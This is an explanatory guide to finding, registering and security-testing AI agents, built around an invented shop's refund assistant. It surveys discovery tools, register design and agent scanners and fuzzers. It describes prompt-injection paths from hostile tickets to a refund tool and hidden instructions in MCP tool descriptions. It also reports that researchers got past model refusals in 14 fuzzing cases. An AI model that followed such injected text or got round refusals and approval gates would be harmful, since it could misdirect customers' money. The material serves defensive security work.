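Wang and colleagues define each step in the control flow as a triple (a, g, t), in which agent a can start target t, a tool or another agent, subject to control policy g. If no control applies, the symbol ⊥ replaces g. For example, (`refund-assistant`, approval gate, `issue_refund`) is a guarded step, and (`refund-assistant`, ⊥, `send_email`) is an unguarded one.

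The graphs contain every step that the code permits. They cannot predict which tools the model will choose for a particular ticket.

### Two questions for the graph

AgentFlow generates an agent bill of materials by listing everything connected to each agent in the component graph. The published query covers prompts, models, capabilities, memory and other agents, but leaves out control policies, even though the graph contains them. Anyone using the bill to check approval gates would have to extend the query.

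The other query looks for a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool. It reports a prompt p, an agent a and a tool c if all three of these conditions hold:

- Information from p can reach a through the data-flow graph.
- Agent a can start c, directly or through other steps in the control-flow graph.
- Agent a can pass arguments to c.

These paths can pass through several agents. If a support agent handed tickets to the refund assistant, the query could trace text from the support agent's prompt to `send_email`.

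Under this definition, an approval gate in the refund assistant does not remove a path from the results, because the control flow still reaches the tool through the gate. The 200-euro ceiling does not remove the path either, because the graph does not describe the code inside a tool. A report therefore identifies a path that someone should examine, though the tool at its end may already have good checks.

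The query also starts from prompts, but the broken-kettle ticket reaches the model as the output of `read_ticket`. The data-flow graph includes that connection, so the shop could write a second query starting from tools that read outside text.

### How much do the different tools find?

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three other generators of AI or agent bills on 100 projects, 20 from each of the five frameworks:

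| Generator | Projects analysed | Components | Connections | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 | Agents, tools, prompts, models, memory and their connections |
| Drako | 100 | 971 | 107 | Agents, tools, prompts and models |
| Cisco AI BOM | 100 | 141 | 22 | Models, with a few agents |
| Trusera AI-BOM | 100 | 3,615 | 0 | Models, packages and other software |

Trusera's generator listed the most components but no agents or tools, so it could not show that an assistant can pay refunds. Drako's generator found 141 agents and 194 tools or other capabilities, but none of its 107 relationships connected an agent to its tools, prompt, model or memory. A reader could see that a project contained a refund tool, but not which agent could use it. Cisco's generator found 22 relationships, 20 of which connected an agent to a model.

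AgentFlow found 403 connections between agents and their capabilities, the most useful kind of connection for a security review. The comparison counts what each program listed but does not measure how much of it was correct. Wang and colleagues also chose which components and connections to count, and every project used a framework that AgentFlow supports. A company that mainly wants a list of packages and models might still prefer Trusera's generator.

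A test on 60 projects from three frameworks produced a similar difference. AgentFlow found a median of 17 components and 28 connections per project. Two programs that mainly read the code's syntax found fewer. The medians were 4 components and 0 connections for Agent-Wiz, and 2.5 components and 2 connections for Agentic Radar. Agentic Radar also failed on 29 of the 60 projects.

### Which projects have a risky path?

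In the full collection, AgentFlow reported a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool in 238 of 5,399 projects, or 4.4%. These projects had 4,357 such paths, an average of 18 each. A sensitive tool could send data outside in 129 projects, access files in 74, query a database in 42 and run commands or code in 41. Some projects fall into more than one group.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 rejected reports, the path existed but they judged the tool harmless:

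- 13 involved reading local files without changing or deleting them.
- 7 involved database queries that could only read.
- 5 involved restricted tools such as calculators.

Whether the first two groups are harmless depends on the data. If a customer could make the refund assistant read other customers' orders, the shop would have a data leak even though nothing in the database changed. An organisation with sensitive files should look at these reports before filtering them out.

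The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found that 9 had a risk it had missed. The causes were mostly the builders' own wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attaches while running, and some of LangGraph's ways of connecting state and tools. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 16%, or 50 to 160 of every 1,000 such agents.

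The analysis is fast enough for regular use. The median project took 14 seconds on a large server, and 95% of projects took less than three minutes. A team could run it on every proposed code change and ask for a review if an agent gains a new connection to a tool.

### Are some frameworks safer than others?

Dividing the flagged projects by the number of projects for each framework gives very different shares:

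| Framework | Projects | Flagged | Share | Constructs AgentFlow recognises | Constructs that describe data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 22 | 7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 48 | 12 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 31 | 6 |
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 27 | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 15 | 4 |

AgentFlow can report a path only if it recognises every connection along it, and it recognises more constructs in some frameworks than in others, so the shares don't show that CrewAI is the safest framework. The three frameworks with the most data-flow constructs also have the three highest shares. Five frameworks are too few to prove that this explains the difference, but AgentFlow missed some risks because of LangGraph's connections, so LangGraph's share is probably too low.

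People also use the frameworks for different purposes. LlamaIndex focuses on documents and databases, so its projects may contain more tools that read files or run queries. There are only 41 Semantic Kernel projects, so one more report would raise that framework's share by more than two percentage points.

A fair comparison would require writing the same agent in each framework, or manually checking a random sample from each. Until someone does that, these shares are not a sound basis for choosing a framework.

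### Agents that code analysis misses

AgentFlow covers only Python and the five frameworks in the table. A refund assistant written with the Claude Agent SDK or in TypeScript would not appear in its results. Frameworks also change quickly, so its maintainers have to keep adding new constructs. An organisation should therefore compare the results with a plain search for imports across all its languages, and manually review the code of any project that only the search finds.

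Tools that the program chooses while running are a harder problem. Suppose the shop's developers replaced the fixed list with this line:

```
shop_tools = [all_tools[name] for name in settings["enabled_tools"]]
```

The code no longer shows whether the assistant can pay refunds, because that now depends on a settings file or database, which may differ between the test and live systems. MCP servers cause the same problem, because the program usually fetches the list of tools from the server at the start of a run. For such agents, the program should record the final list of tools each time it starts.

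Source code analysis also misses connections outside the code. AgentFlow connects agents that share a session. But in the case of the wrong refund account, the information passed from the support agent to the refund assistant through the order database, using two different tools, and none of AgentFlow's data-flow connections describes that route.

Bare API loops are the hardest to find. They contain no framework constructs, only a list, a loop and some functions with names of the builder's choosing. Because the loop has to read the model's tool calls, a search for the API's field names can still find many of them:

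```
git grep -lE --all-match -e 'tools"? *[=:]' \
                         -e 'tool_calls|tool_use|function_call'
```

This command lists files that both define tools and handle a tool call. It would find the bare loop shown earlier. It would miss loops whose parts are in separate files, and loops in which the program extracts commands from the model's plain text. It would also return programs that use a tool call only to get structured output, such as the date and total from an invoice. Somebody has to read the results, starting with the programs that hold keys for payments, email or customer data.

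General code analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL can make these searches more precise, but they need suitable rules. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested such analysers on a benchmark of flaws in agents that run on the user's machine, and the analysers found only 14 to 25% of the flaws. Their standard rules cover ordinary web and server code but not agent components such as permission gates or code that writes to an agent's memory. The paper adds rules for these components without changing the analysers, and a company that already uses Semgrep or CodeQL could add rules for its own agent loops in the same way.

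Other analysers look for particular faults in code already identified as an agent's. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents one that detects loops which can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit. The paper also describes Agent Audit, which looks for problems such as exposed credentials and excessive privileges.

Source code also contains agents that are not in use. A repository may hold a tutorial, a hackathon prototype or an agent that a team replaced a year ago. Conversely, a live agent may exist only in a notebook on an analyst's laptop. The shop should record the repository, version and probable owner of each agent it finds, so that it can later match them with running programs.

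## How can running agents be found and kept on a register?

Code searches miss some agents, so the shop also has to look for signs of running agents. It can record the results in a register, a maintained list of its agents with an owner and a status for each.

### Signs of a running agent

Infrastructure software has no label for agents. Rozen (2026), in *AI Workload Discovery*, explains that Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many servers, treats an agent like any other container running Python. Rozen heads ARMO, which sells discovery software, but the point holds for ordinary servers too. An organisation therefore has to infer agents from indirect evidence:

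| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Processes on laptops and servers | The agent libraries a program has loaded, and the account running it | Bare API loops, machines without a sensor, and jobs that end between two checks |
| Outbound connections | Which machine or program contacts a model service | Agents with local models, and the difference between an agent and a person using a chatbot |
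| Gateway logs | Model and tool calls through the gateway, with the credential used | Agents that connect directly |
| API keys and bills | Continuing use of a key, even if nobody remembers its purpose | Separate agents behind a shared key, and keys that employees pay for themselves |
| Cloud inventories | Agents and models on the cloud supplier's managed AI services | Agents in ordinary containers |
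| Identity directories | Accounts, their permissions and sometimes their owners | Agents that use an employee's login or a shared account |

A loaded library is stronger evidence that an agent is running than an installed one. A container image may include LangChain without using it, but a process that has loaded LangChain's agent module is very probably an agent. Detecting loaded libraries requires a sensor inside the container or in the server's kernel. A loaded model SDK is weaker evidence, because the program may only use the model to translate text. Requests for graphics processors reveal programs that run their own models, but most agents call a model hosted elsewhere and don't need special hardware.

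Connection monitoring can produce false alarms. DefendAI's *AgentDiscover Scanner*, the guide to an open-source discovery program, includes sample output in which the program labels a Mail program's connection as Google AI. The connection uses port 993, the standard port for reading email, so it was almost certainly ordinary email.

Monitoring can also miss real model calls. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, uses hundreds of changing addresses that a monitor can't reliably recognise. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, is a better source because it records the caller and the model. By default, DefendAI's program searches only the last hour of that log in one region, so it could easily miss an agent that runs once a week.

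If the refund assistant ran in its locked-down container, its requests would go through a proxy, and a network monitor would show only that proxy on the host. The proxy's own log therefore has to record which container made each request.

Checking bills is slower but can reveal forgotten agents. If an API key that marketing requested for a two-week trial still costs 90 euros a month, some program is using it. Somebody then has to find out whether that program is an agent.

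Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026) suggests working backwards from sensitive systems before searching more broadly. The shop could list every key and account that can issue refunds and identify the program using each one. That would find any agent able to pay out money, however its builder wrote it.

### Why discovery products miss agents built in code

Many products find agents by reading lists that particular platforms keep. Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery* describes a service that reads agent settings from Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. The service is meant for agents built there with low-code or no-code tools. The refund assistant runs on the shop's own server, so it is on neither platform's list.

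MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has scanners that look for agents on ten platforms. The scanners find LangChain agents through the monitoring service LangSmith. MuleSoft assumes that teams building with LangChain have their agents in LangSmith, but tracing to LangSmith is off by default. An SDK-built agent is easier to find if it runs on one of the ten platforms, such as Amazon's AgentCore.

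Security products for laptops often detect agents by looking for named applications. Microsoft says its Defender security software supports more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. A separate page for administrators, which Microsoft (2026) offered as a preview in August, detects seven products and can block only OpenClaw. Neither list includes a Python script that an employee wrote with an agent SDK.

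Some suppliers now say that they cover custom code:

- Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) announced an inventory of every agent in a customer's cloud accounts, using the company's Cortex Cloud service. The announcement does not explain how the service recognises an agent in an ordinary container. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* describes a list of AI packages, such as LangChain, in each application. That would point to possible agents but not show what they can do.
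- Wiz's *Seeing AI Clearly* includes custom agents built in code and says that Wiz, a cloud security company, finds them by combining several signals.
- ARMO's product observes loaded libraries and connections in Kubernetes, without any work by the agent's developers. It would find the refund assistant only if the shop moved it to Kubernetes.
- Cato Networks' *What is Custom AI Agents Security* covers agents built with LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK or direct API calls, but a developer has to connect each one. This can protect an agent that the shop already knows about, but it can't find an unknown one.

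These product descriptions all come from the suppliers. A buyer can test them by running two harmless agents on an ordinary server, one built with a framework and one written as a bare loop, and checking whether the product lists both.

### The company with 18,000 agents

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its laptops and other endpoints, of which it had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, presented the figures in September in a speech introducing Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the feature.

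The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are finished coding tools. The total may include few or no agents built from SDKs, so the case is weak evidence about them.

CrowdStrike (2026) says the inventory covers running and dormant agents, but neither its announcement nor Columbus's article explains what counts as one agent. Other suppliers' rules produce very different totals:

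| Supplier's rule | What counts as one agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | A combination of user, device and type of agent | Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop counts once |
| DefendAI | Each component that calls a model, stores memory or uses a tool, among others | One application with three worker agents counts as 15 |
| Palo Alto Networks, for Amazon Bedrock | Each saved version of an agent | An agent with five versions counts as five |
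| Palo Alto Networks, for Azure | The agent itself | An agent that its builder has changed five times counts once |

A count of 18,000 agents could mean 6,000 developers with three coding tools each under Microsoft's rule, or 1,200 applications with 15 components each under DefendAI's. The 300 may also be a count of approved products or projects, in which case one approval could cover hundreds of installations. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, which means AI that employees use without the IT department's knowledge or approval.

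An independent survey with a stated sample and method would better show how common such gaps are. The article cites VentureBeat's July 2026 survey of 116 companies, but the figures it quotes cover isolating agents, not listing them. CrowdStrike told investors that companies have about 90 agents per employee and attributed the figure to outside research it did not name.

### From several sightings to one agent

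One agent can appear in several sources under different names. In this invented example, shared identifiers connect the records for the refund assistant:

| Source | Record | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Code scan | An agent in `refund.py` | Repository `service-tools`, commit `8f2c` |
| Build system | A container image | Commit `8f2c`, image digest `51ab` |
| Server | Two running containers | Image digest `51ab`, account `refund-bot` |
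| Gateway | 4,100 model calls last week | Account `refund-bot` |
| Identity directory | A service account that a customer service developer requested | Account `refund-bot` |

The commit links the code to the image, the digest links the image to the containers, and the account links the containers to the model calls and a person. The two containers are copies of one agent, so they need only one entry in the register.

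A container image's digest is a checksum of its contents. Matching on the digest is safer than matching on a tag such as `latest`, which developers can later move to a different image. Cartography, an open-source program that maps an organisation's infrastructure, matches on digests in its *AIBOM Schema*. The program attaches the results of an AI component scan to an image's digest, then to every container running that image.

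The digest changes whenever developers rebuild the image. Cartography therefore also calculates an identifier from more stable details, such as the component's name, type, framework and file path. If a developer moved `refund.py` to another folder, this identifier would change too, and a person might have to confirm that it was still the same agent.

A failed scan also needs a record. Cartography keeps an entry for a scan that did not finish, so that an unexamined image isn't mistaken for one without agents (*AIBOM Configuration*).

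Shared accounts cause false matches. If the refund assistant and the support agent both used `refund-bot`, they would look like one agent in the gateway log. The shop should merge records automatically only when an identifier belongs to one agent, and treat similar names or matching times as possible matches for a person to check.

The shop can then look up each agent in the register by its repository and account. If an agent has no entry, its likely owner is whoever deployed it, requested its key or last changed its code. If that person has left, their former manager can take responsibility until the shop decides whether to keep the agent.

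DefendAI's program labels an agent "confirmed" if it finds both code and activity, "unknown" if it finds only code, and "ghost" if it finds activity without code. DefendAI rates every ghost as critical, but the explanation may be harmless, such as a scan that didn't include the right repository.

### How many agents are still missing?

A company can use two incomplete searches to estimate how many agents both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a company's code scan finds 60 agents, its network logs show 50, and 30 appear in both. The company knows of 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 agents.

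The network logs contain half of the agents that the code scan found. If they also contain half of all the agents, then the 50 in the logs are half of the total:

N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 agents would still be missing. Chance alone leaves a margin of roughly 15 either way on the total.

The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, so that an agent in the code scan is no more likely than any other to appear in the network logs. In practice, both methods tend to find the same easy cases. An agent built with a popular framework that connects directly to a well-known model service is easy to find both ways, while a bare loop behind a shared proxy is hard to find either way. The next table shows an invented company with both kinds:

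| Agents | True number | Code scan | Network logs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard to find | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, but the company has 200 agents. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 36 × 30 / 27 = 40 and 24 × 20 / 3 = 160. But the second result depends on only three matches, and would be 240 with two matches or 120 with four.

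Other errors make the estimate too high. If the company failed to recognise five of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 60 × 50 / 25 = 120. If ten of the agents found only in code were abandoned prototypes, the company should remove them first, which would lower the estimate of running agents to 50 × 50 / 30, or about 83.

Neither method can find a script that runs a local model on an employee's own laptop, so the estimate does not cover such agents. The figure of 100 is therefore a rough minimum, provided the company has removed the prototypes and checked the matches. Comparing estimates over time is useful only if the company keeps the same methods and definition of an agent.

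### What belongs in a register entry?

An entry should contain enough information to find the agent, contact its owner and switch it off:

| Field | Refund assistant | What should update it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | Refund assistant, pays refunds on customers' tickets | A new use |
| Owner and deputy | Head of customer service, and one of the developers | Either person leaves or changes role |
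| Status | In use | Approval, suspension or retirement |
| Code and version | `service-tools`, release 18 | Each release |
| Location | Container on the company server | A move to another server or platform |
| Model | `model-x` | A change of model or supplier |
| Tools and approvals | Four tools, with an employee approving refunds above 100 euros | A change to any tool or approval gate |
| Data | Tickets and orders, including personal data | A new data source |
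| Accounts and keys | `refund-bot` and the ID of the payment key, but not the key itself | A new, replaced or cancelled credential |
| Logs | Location of the audit log, and how long the shop keeps it | A change to either |
| Last seen | Date and source of the latest sighting | Each discovery run |
| Next review | Date | A completed review or an incident |

Commercial registers may require much less information. Semperis' *Practice Checkpoint 3*, a tutorial from an identity security company, lists the minimum for adding an agent to Microsoft's register: a name, an agent identity, the owners, the creator and two dates. The shop would have to record the repository, tools and approvals as additional information or keep them elsewhere.

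The shop should update as many fields as possible automatically. Its release process can fill in the version, model and tools, and discovery runs can fill in the date the agent was last seen. A change of owner is easy to miss because nothing in the agent changes. Microsoft requires a human sponsor for every agent identity, and Microsoft's workflows send a notification when the sponsor leaves or changes role. The shop could send similar notifications by connecting its register to its staff records.

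An automatic register can still be out of date or misleading. Okta, which sells identity management, updates its list of agents from other platforms each time the customer runs an import. With monthly imports, a new agent could run for weeks before appearing on the list. Microsoft Defender stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so counting every row would count the same agent many times. Microsoft's sample query selects the latest snapshot of each agent and leaves out deleted agents.

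If an agent has been inactive for a month, the register should prompt its owner to check it, but should not close the entry automatically, because some agents, such as one that helps with the annual accounts, may run only once a year. To retire an agent, the shop should stop its containers, cancel its keys and remove its permissions. It should keep the closed entry, because an investigator may later need to know who owned an agent that appears in an old log. If a discovery run finds a retired agent, someone should investigate.

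### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra and Okta

A register entry describes an agent, while an identity in a directory lets the agent log in. Microsoft keeps the register in Agent 365, which it released for general use on May 1 (Microsoft, 2026), and manages agents' accounts and permissions in Entra, its identity directory.

Semperis' *The Agent Registry* explains that Microsoft's register accepts agents registered without an Entra identity. An administrator can look up such an agent's owner but can't use Entra to control its access.

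Older agents have the reverse problem. If the refund assistant logs in through an ordinary app registration, the directory lists its account but doesn't identify it as an agent. Microsoft explains how to move such agents to the newer agent identities, and how to give these identities to agents on other companies' clouds. But the shop first has to know which of its accounts belong to agents.

Blocking an agent can also have different effects depending on where an administrator does it. According to Semperis, blocking an agent's identity in the Microsoft 365 admin center disables it in Entra too, and Entra then issues no new access tokens. Disabling the identity only in Entra leaves the agent visible in the register, and users can still try to start it, but its login should fail.

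Neither action would necessarily stop the refund assistant from paying refunds. If the assistant uses a key from the payment provider, that key works without Entra, so the shop also has to cancel it with the provider. The register entry should therefore list every credential, not just the directory account.

Okta's import feature collects agents from platforms such as Workday, LangSmith and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its discovery service adds three sources: CrowdStrike's endpoint data, builder platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, and permissions that employees grant to outside applications in managed browsers. Okta calls agents on builder platforms "homegrown", but an agent in a container on the shop's own server would probably appear in none of these sources.

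### Registration, discovery or refused credentials?

Builders who register their agents provide information that no sensor can detect, such as an agent's purpose and who is responsible for it. But busy or careless builders don't register. Rozen argues that any method relying on developers will miss the agents that most need finding, and that stricter labelling rules won't solve this.

Automatic discovery finds some of those agents, but only after they have started running, and it rarely identifies their purpose. Suppliers disagree about how much of the process to automate. Columbus describes a demonstration in which CrowdStrike's product found an engineer's Claude agent and enrolled it with CrowdStrike's identity provider without human involvement. MuleSoft has a person review each agent before the scanner adds it to the register.

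Automatic entries are useful because nobody has to remember to create them, but registration should not give an unreviewed agent any new permissions. MuleSoft's approach has a different weakness, because a reviewer can leave an agent off the register. Every running agent should have an entry, even if nobody has approved it, with a status such as "unreviewed" or "blocked".

Refusing credentials to unregistered agents is the strongest of the three methods, because it gives builders a reason to register before an agent can do harm. The shop would issue model keys, service accounts and payment permissions only for registered agents. This works only if the network limits described earlier also prevent builders from using their own keys. It also doesn't affect existing keys. Replacing those would reveal any unregistered agents that depend on them but could interrupt important work, so the shop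 should check each key's recent use first.

Strict refusal can also make the logs less accurate, because a developer who has to wait two weeks for a key may borrow a colleague's, and the agent's activity will then be logged under the wrong name. The shop could avoid this by issuing trial keys immediately in exchange for a name, a purpose and an owner. Each key could have a spending cap of 20 euros, give no access to customer data and expire after 30 days. A builder who wanted to keep the agent running or connect it to real orders would then have to complete the register entry.

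## How can an organisation assess an agent before and after release?

A complete register entry describes an agent but does not show whether it is safe to give that agent access to customers' money. To find out, the shop can rank its agents by what they may do, scan their code and settings, test the most powerful ones while they run, and repeat parts of this work when an agent's powers change. Ranking comes first because testing a running agent takes a lot of work. The shop needs a copy of its systems without real customers or money, and somebody has to examine the results.

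### Ranking agents by their powers

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an agent bill of materials with a risk score. The format has ten groups of fields. For the refund assistant, they might contain:

| Group | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose and version |
| Model | `model-x`, its supplier and where it runs |
| Prompts | A hash of the instructions, and who may change them |
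| Tools | The four tools, with their permissions and side effects |
| Memory and data | Tickets and orders, and how long the shop keeps sessions |
| Orchestration | The SDK, the cap on turns, and the sandbox |
| Autonomy and authority | Refunds of up to 100 euros without an employee, and an emergency stop |
| Other agents | Handoffs from the support agent |
| Audit | The events that the audit log covers |
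| Provenance | The commit, a signature and a link to the software bill |

Builders can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, so they can start with an incomplete file.

A program then calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs. The next table shows these inputs for three of the shop's agents: the refund assistant, the support agent that can change refund accounts, and an agent that only suggests a category for each ticket.

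| Input | Refund assistant | Support agent | Ticket sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays up to 100 euros alone | Changes accounts alone | Only makes suggestions |
| Most powerful tool | Pays refunds | Changes where refunds go | Reads tickets |
| Sensitivity of data | Orders and personal data | Orders and personal data | Personal data in tickets |
| External exposure | Reads strangers' tickets, sends emails | Reads strangers' messages, sends replies | Reads strangers' tickets, sends nothing |
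| Lasting memory | Paused runs | Stored conversations | None |
| Weak governance | Little | No approval for account changes | Little |

Governance is weak if, for example, a powerful tool has no approval gate, the agent has no logging or no emergency stop, or its credentials are too broad.

The refund assistant and the support agent need a full assessment before release, while a scan may be enough for the ticket sorter. Dutta and Moharir recommend prioritising agents that combine high autonomy with powerful tools. Seven of the 13 open-source agents they examined were in this group, and the refund assistant probably is too.

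The shop should also estimate the largest possible loss, which a score out of 100 does not show. If each of a day's 300 tickets led to one unapproved refund of 100 euros, the shop would lose 30,000 euros.

### How reliable is the ranking?

To check their score, Dutta and Moharir calculated a second one with a different formula. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but they gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents. The shop can therefore use the score to decide which agents to examine first, but not to approve every agent below a certain label. The agreement also doesn't show that either score predicts harm, since the same researchers wrote both formulas.

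The researchers then made 33 changes to the 13 files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or switching off logging. Their program detected all 33 and identified the type of each. The program is useful for reviewing releases, but the test was easy because every change altered a field that the program compares. If a developer gave the refund assistant a new tool without updating the file, the program would find no change. The shop should therefore generate as much of the file as possible from the code, for instance with an analyser like AgentFlow.

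The comparison with other formats is weaker evidence. AgentRiskBOM covers 14 of 16 dimensions, compared with 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials and 1.5 for an AI bill of materials. But Dutta and Moharir chose the dimensions, and 13 of the 16 are features that only their format has.

The researchers also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice each kind of risk. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for software bills of materials and 20.9% for AI bills of materials. This is largely because the format was designed to include the fields on their list. They did not run any attacks, so the scenarios don't show whether the format prevents harm.

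The score also depends on how people describe an agent's powers. If the support agent's builder described `change_refund_account` as "updates customer details", the agent could rank well below the refund assistant, even though it can redirect the same money.

### Scanning code and configuration

A scan looks for known kinds of mistake without running the agent. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner for agents written in Python. Agent Audit looks for specific flaws, including some inside the agent's tools, whereas AgentFlow maps an agent's parts and connections.

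Suppose the shop's lookup tool contained this mistake:

```
@tool
def find_order(order_id: str):
    return cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{order_id}'")
```

The function pastes the order number directly into a database command. Agent Audit would look for the flaw in four steps:

1. It recognises the tool boundary. The `@tool` line shows that a model can call this function and choose its arguments, so a finding here starts with a confidence of 0.90. In an ordinary function it would start at 0.55.
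2. It follows `order_id` through the function. This is called taint tracking, because it treats the value as contaminated until something makes it safe.
3. It looks for a protective step, such as passing the value to the database as a parameter. If it finds one, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20.
4. It checks whether the value reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, a shell command or a function that runs text as code.

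The scanner hides findings with a confidence below 0.30. It reports findings as information from 0.30 and as warnings from 0.60, and recommends blocking a release from 0.92. If no other adjustments applied, the finding for the lookup tool would have a confidence of 0.90 and be reported as a warning. A protective step would lower the confidence to 0.18, so the scanner would hide the finding.

The scanner can hide a real flaw because it counts a type check as protection. Confirming that an order number is text does not stop the text from containing a database command. For tools that handle money or customer data, the shop should also review the hidden findings.

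Agent Audit also reads MCP configuration files, which many general scanners ignore. It looks for servers with access to too many folders, servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and exposed secrets. A separate command connects to a running MCP server and examines its tool descriptions without calling the tools. It can detect hidden instructions in a description, or a tool whose name imitates one on another server.

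Zhang and colleagues compared Agent Audit with two general scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on 22 code samples containing 42 known flaws:

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported share found | 95.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |

Bandit's column adds up to only 37 of the 42 flaws, and the paper does not explain the other five. Measured against all 42, Bandit's share would be 26.2%, still far behind Agent Audit's.

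A more serious limitation is that the same researchers wrote the scanner and chose the samples, and a scanner naturally does well on flaws its makers had in mind. The samples include well-known LangChain flaws from 2023 and several kinds of MCP mistake for which Agent Audit has special rules.

Agent Audit scans about 22,000 lines in 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough to run on every code change. But it follows data only within a single function. If `find_order` passed the order number to a helper function that built the database command, the scanner could miss the flaw. It also checks JavaScript and TypeScript only with a simple text search.

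No general scanner can check the shop's business rules either. If a developer deleted the 200-euro limit from `issue_refund`, the remaining code would still be valid and contain no dangerous database or shell command. A test that requests a 201-euro refund would reveal the change.

### Testing a running agent

Testing an agent while it runs can show whether a suspected flaw causes harm in practice. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a program that does this by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs and observing what happens.

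AgentFuzz first searches the agent's code for dangerous operations and the routes that lead to them. A language model then writes ordinary requests that should make the agent take one of those routes. AgentFuzz measures how close each request comes to the operation, rewrites the most promising ones and uses harmless test data to check whether a user's text can reach it.

In tests of 20 open-source agents with web services, AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of them. Manual checks confirmed all 34. The researchers also examined 83 of the dangerous operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one flaw it had missed. Triggering that flaw required a second message, but AgentFuzz tests one message at a time.

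In 14 of the 34 cases, Liu and colleagues had to get around the model's refusals or the builder's instructions before they could exploit the flaw, and they succeeded in all 14. If an agent passes a test only because the model refused a suspicious request, the flaw is still in the agent's code, and a different wording or model may expose it.

Some flaws take several messages to trigger. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, AgentLens, that can test for them in three stages.

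In the first stage, AgentLens builds a graph of the agent's components and the connections between them. It adds possible weaknesses to the graph, using public vulnerability reports and a model that reads the code. It also records the agent's defences, such as input checks and approval gates.

In the second stage, it looks for paths from a place where outsiders can supply text to an operation that could do harm. For the refund assistant, one path would be:

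```
ticket ──> read_ticket ──> refund-assistant ──> approval gate ──> issue_refund
```

AgentLens removes duplicate paths and can rank the rest if there is no time to test them all:

Priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the total severity of its weaknesses, and its length is the number of components. AgentLens divides each by the highest value among the agent's paths, so both range from 0 to 1. A path with a severity of 0.8 and a length of 0.5 scores 0.41. The most severe path scores 0.40 if it is also the longest, so AgentLens would test it second. Longer paths are less urgent because an attack can fail at each component.

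In the third stage, AgentLens writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns for each path and runs it against the agent with all its defences in place. It checks the result against conditions the researchers set in advance, and security experts review the findings.

| Agent | Components with a possible weakness | Paths | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
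| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Much of the benefit comes from narrowing the search from 535 marked components to 70 paths, almost two thirds of which led to a confirmed flaw. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in these five agents. To estimate how many AgentLens misses, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. On its own, the model that AgentLens uses found at most two in each of three attempts. A team should run AgentLens more than once because its results vary slightly. In five runs on Aider, it found seven or eight flaws each time.

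All five agents are software engineering tools. Their dangerous operations include running code and changing files, while the refund assistant's main risk is a valid payment to the wrong person. The shop would have to define that outcome as a violation before a program like AgentLens could detect it.

### Why did Agent Audit find 40 flaws in one test and none in another?

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on two agent programs. They counted only flaws that they could confirm:

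| Program tested | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Agent Audit scored 40 out of 42 in its makers' test and zero on Langflow in a later test, but the two tests measured different things. The makers counted a finding if it gave the right file and line, whereas the later test counted it only if the flaw could cause harm while the agent was running. For example, Agent Audit reported keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials, but they were dummy keys that gave access to nothing.

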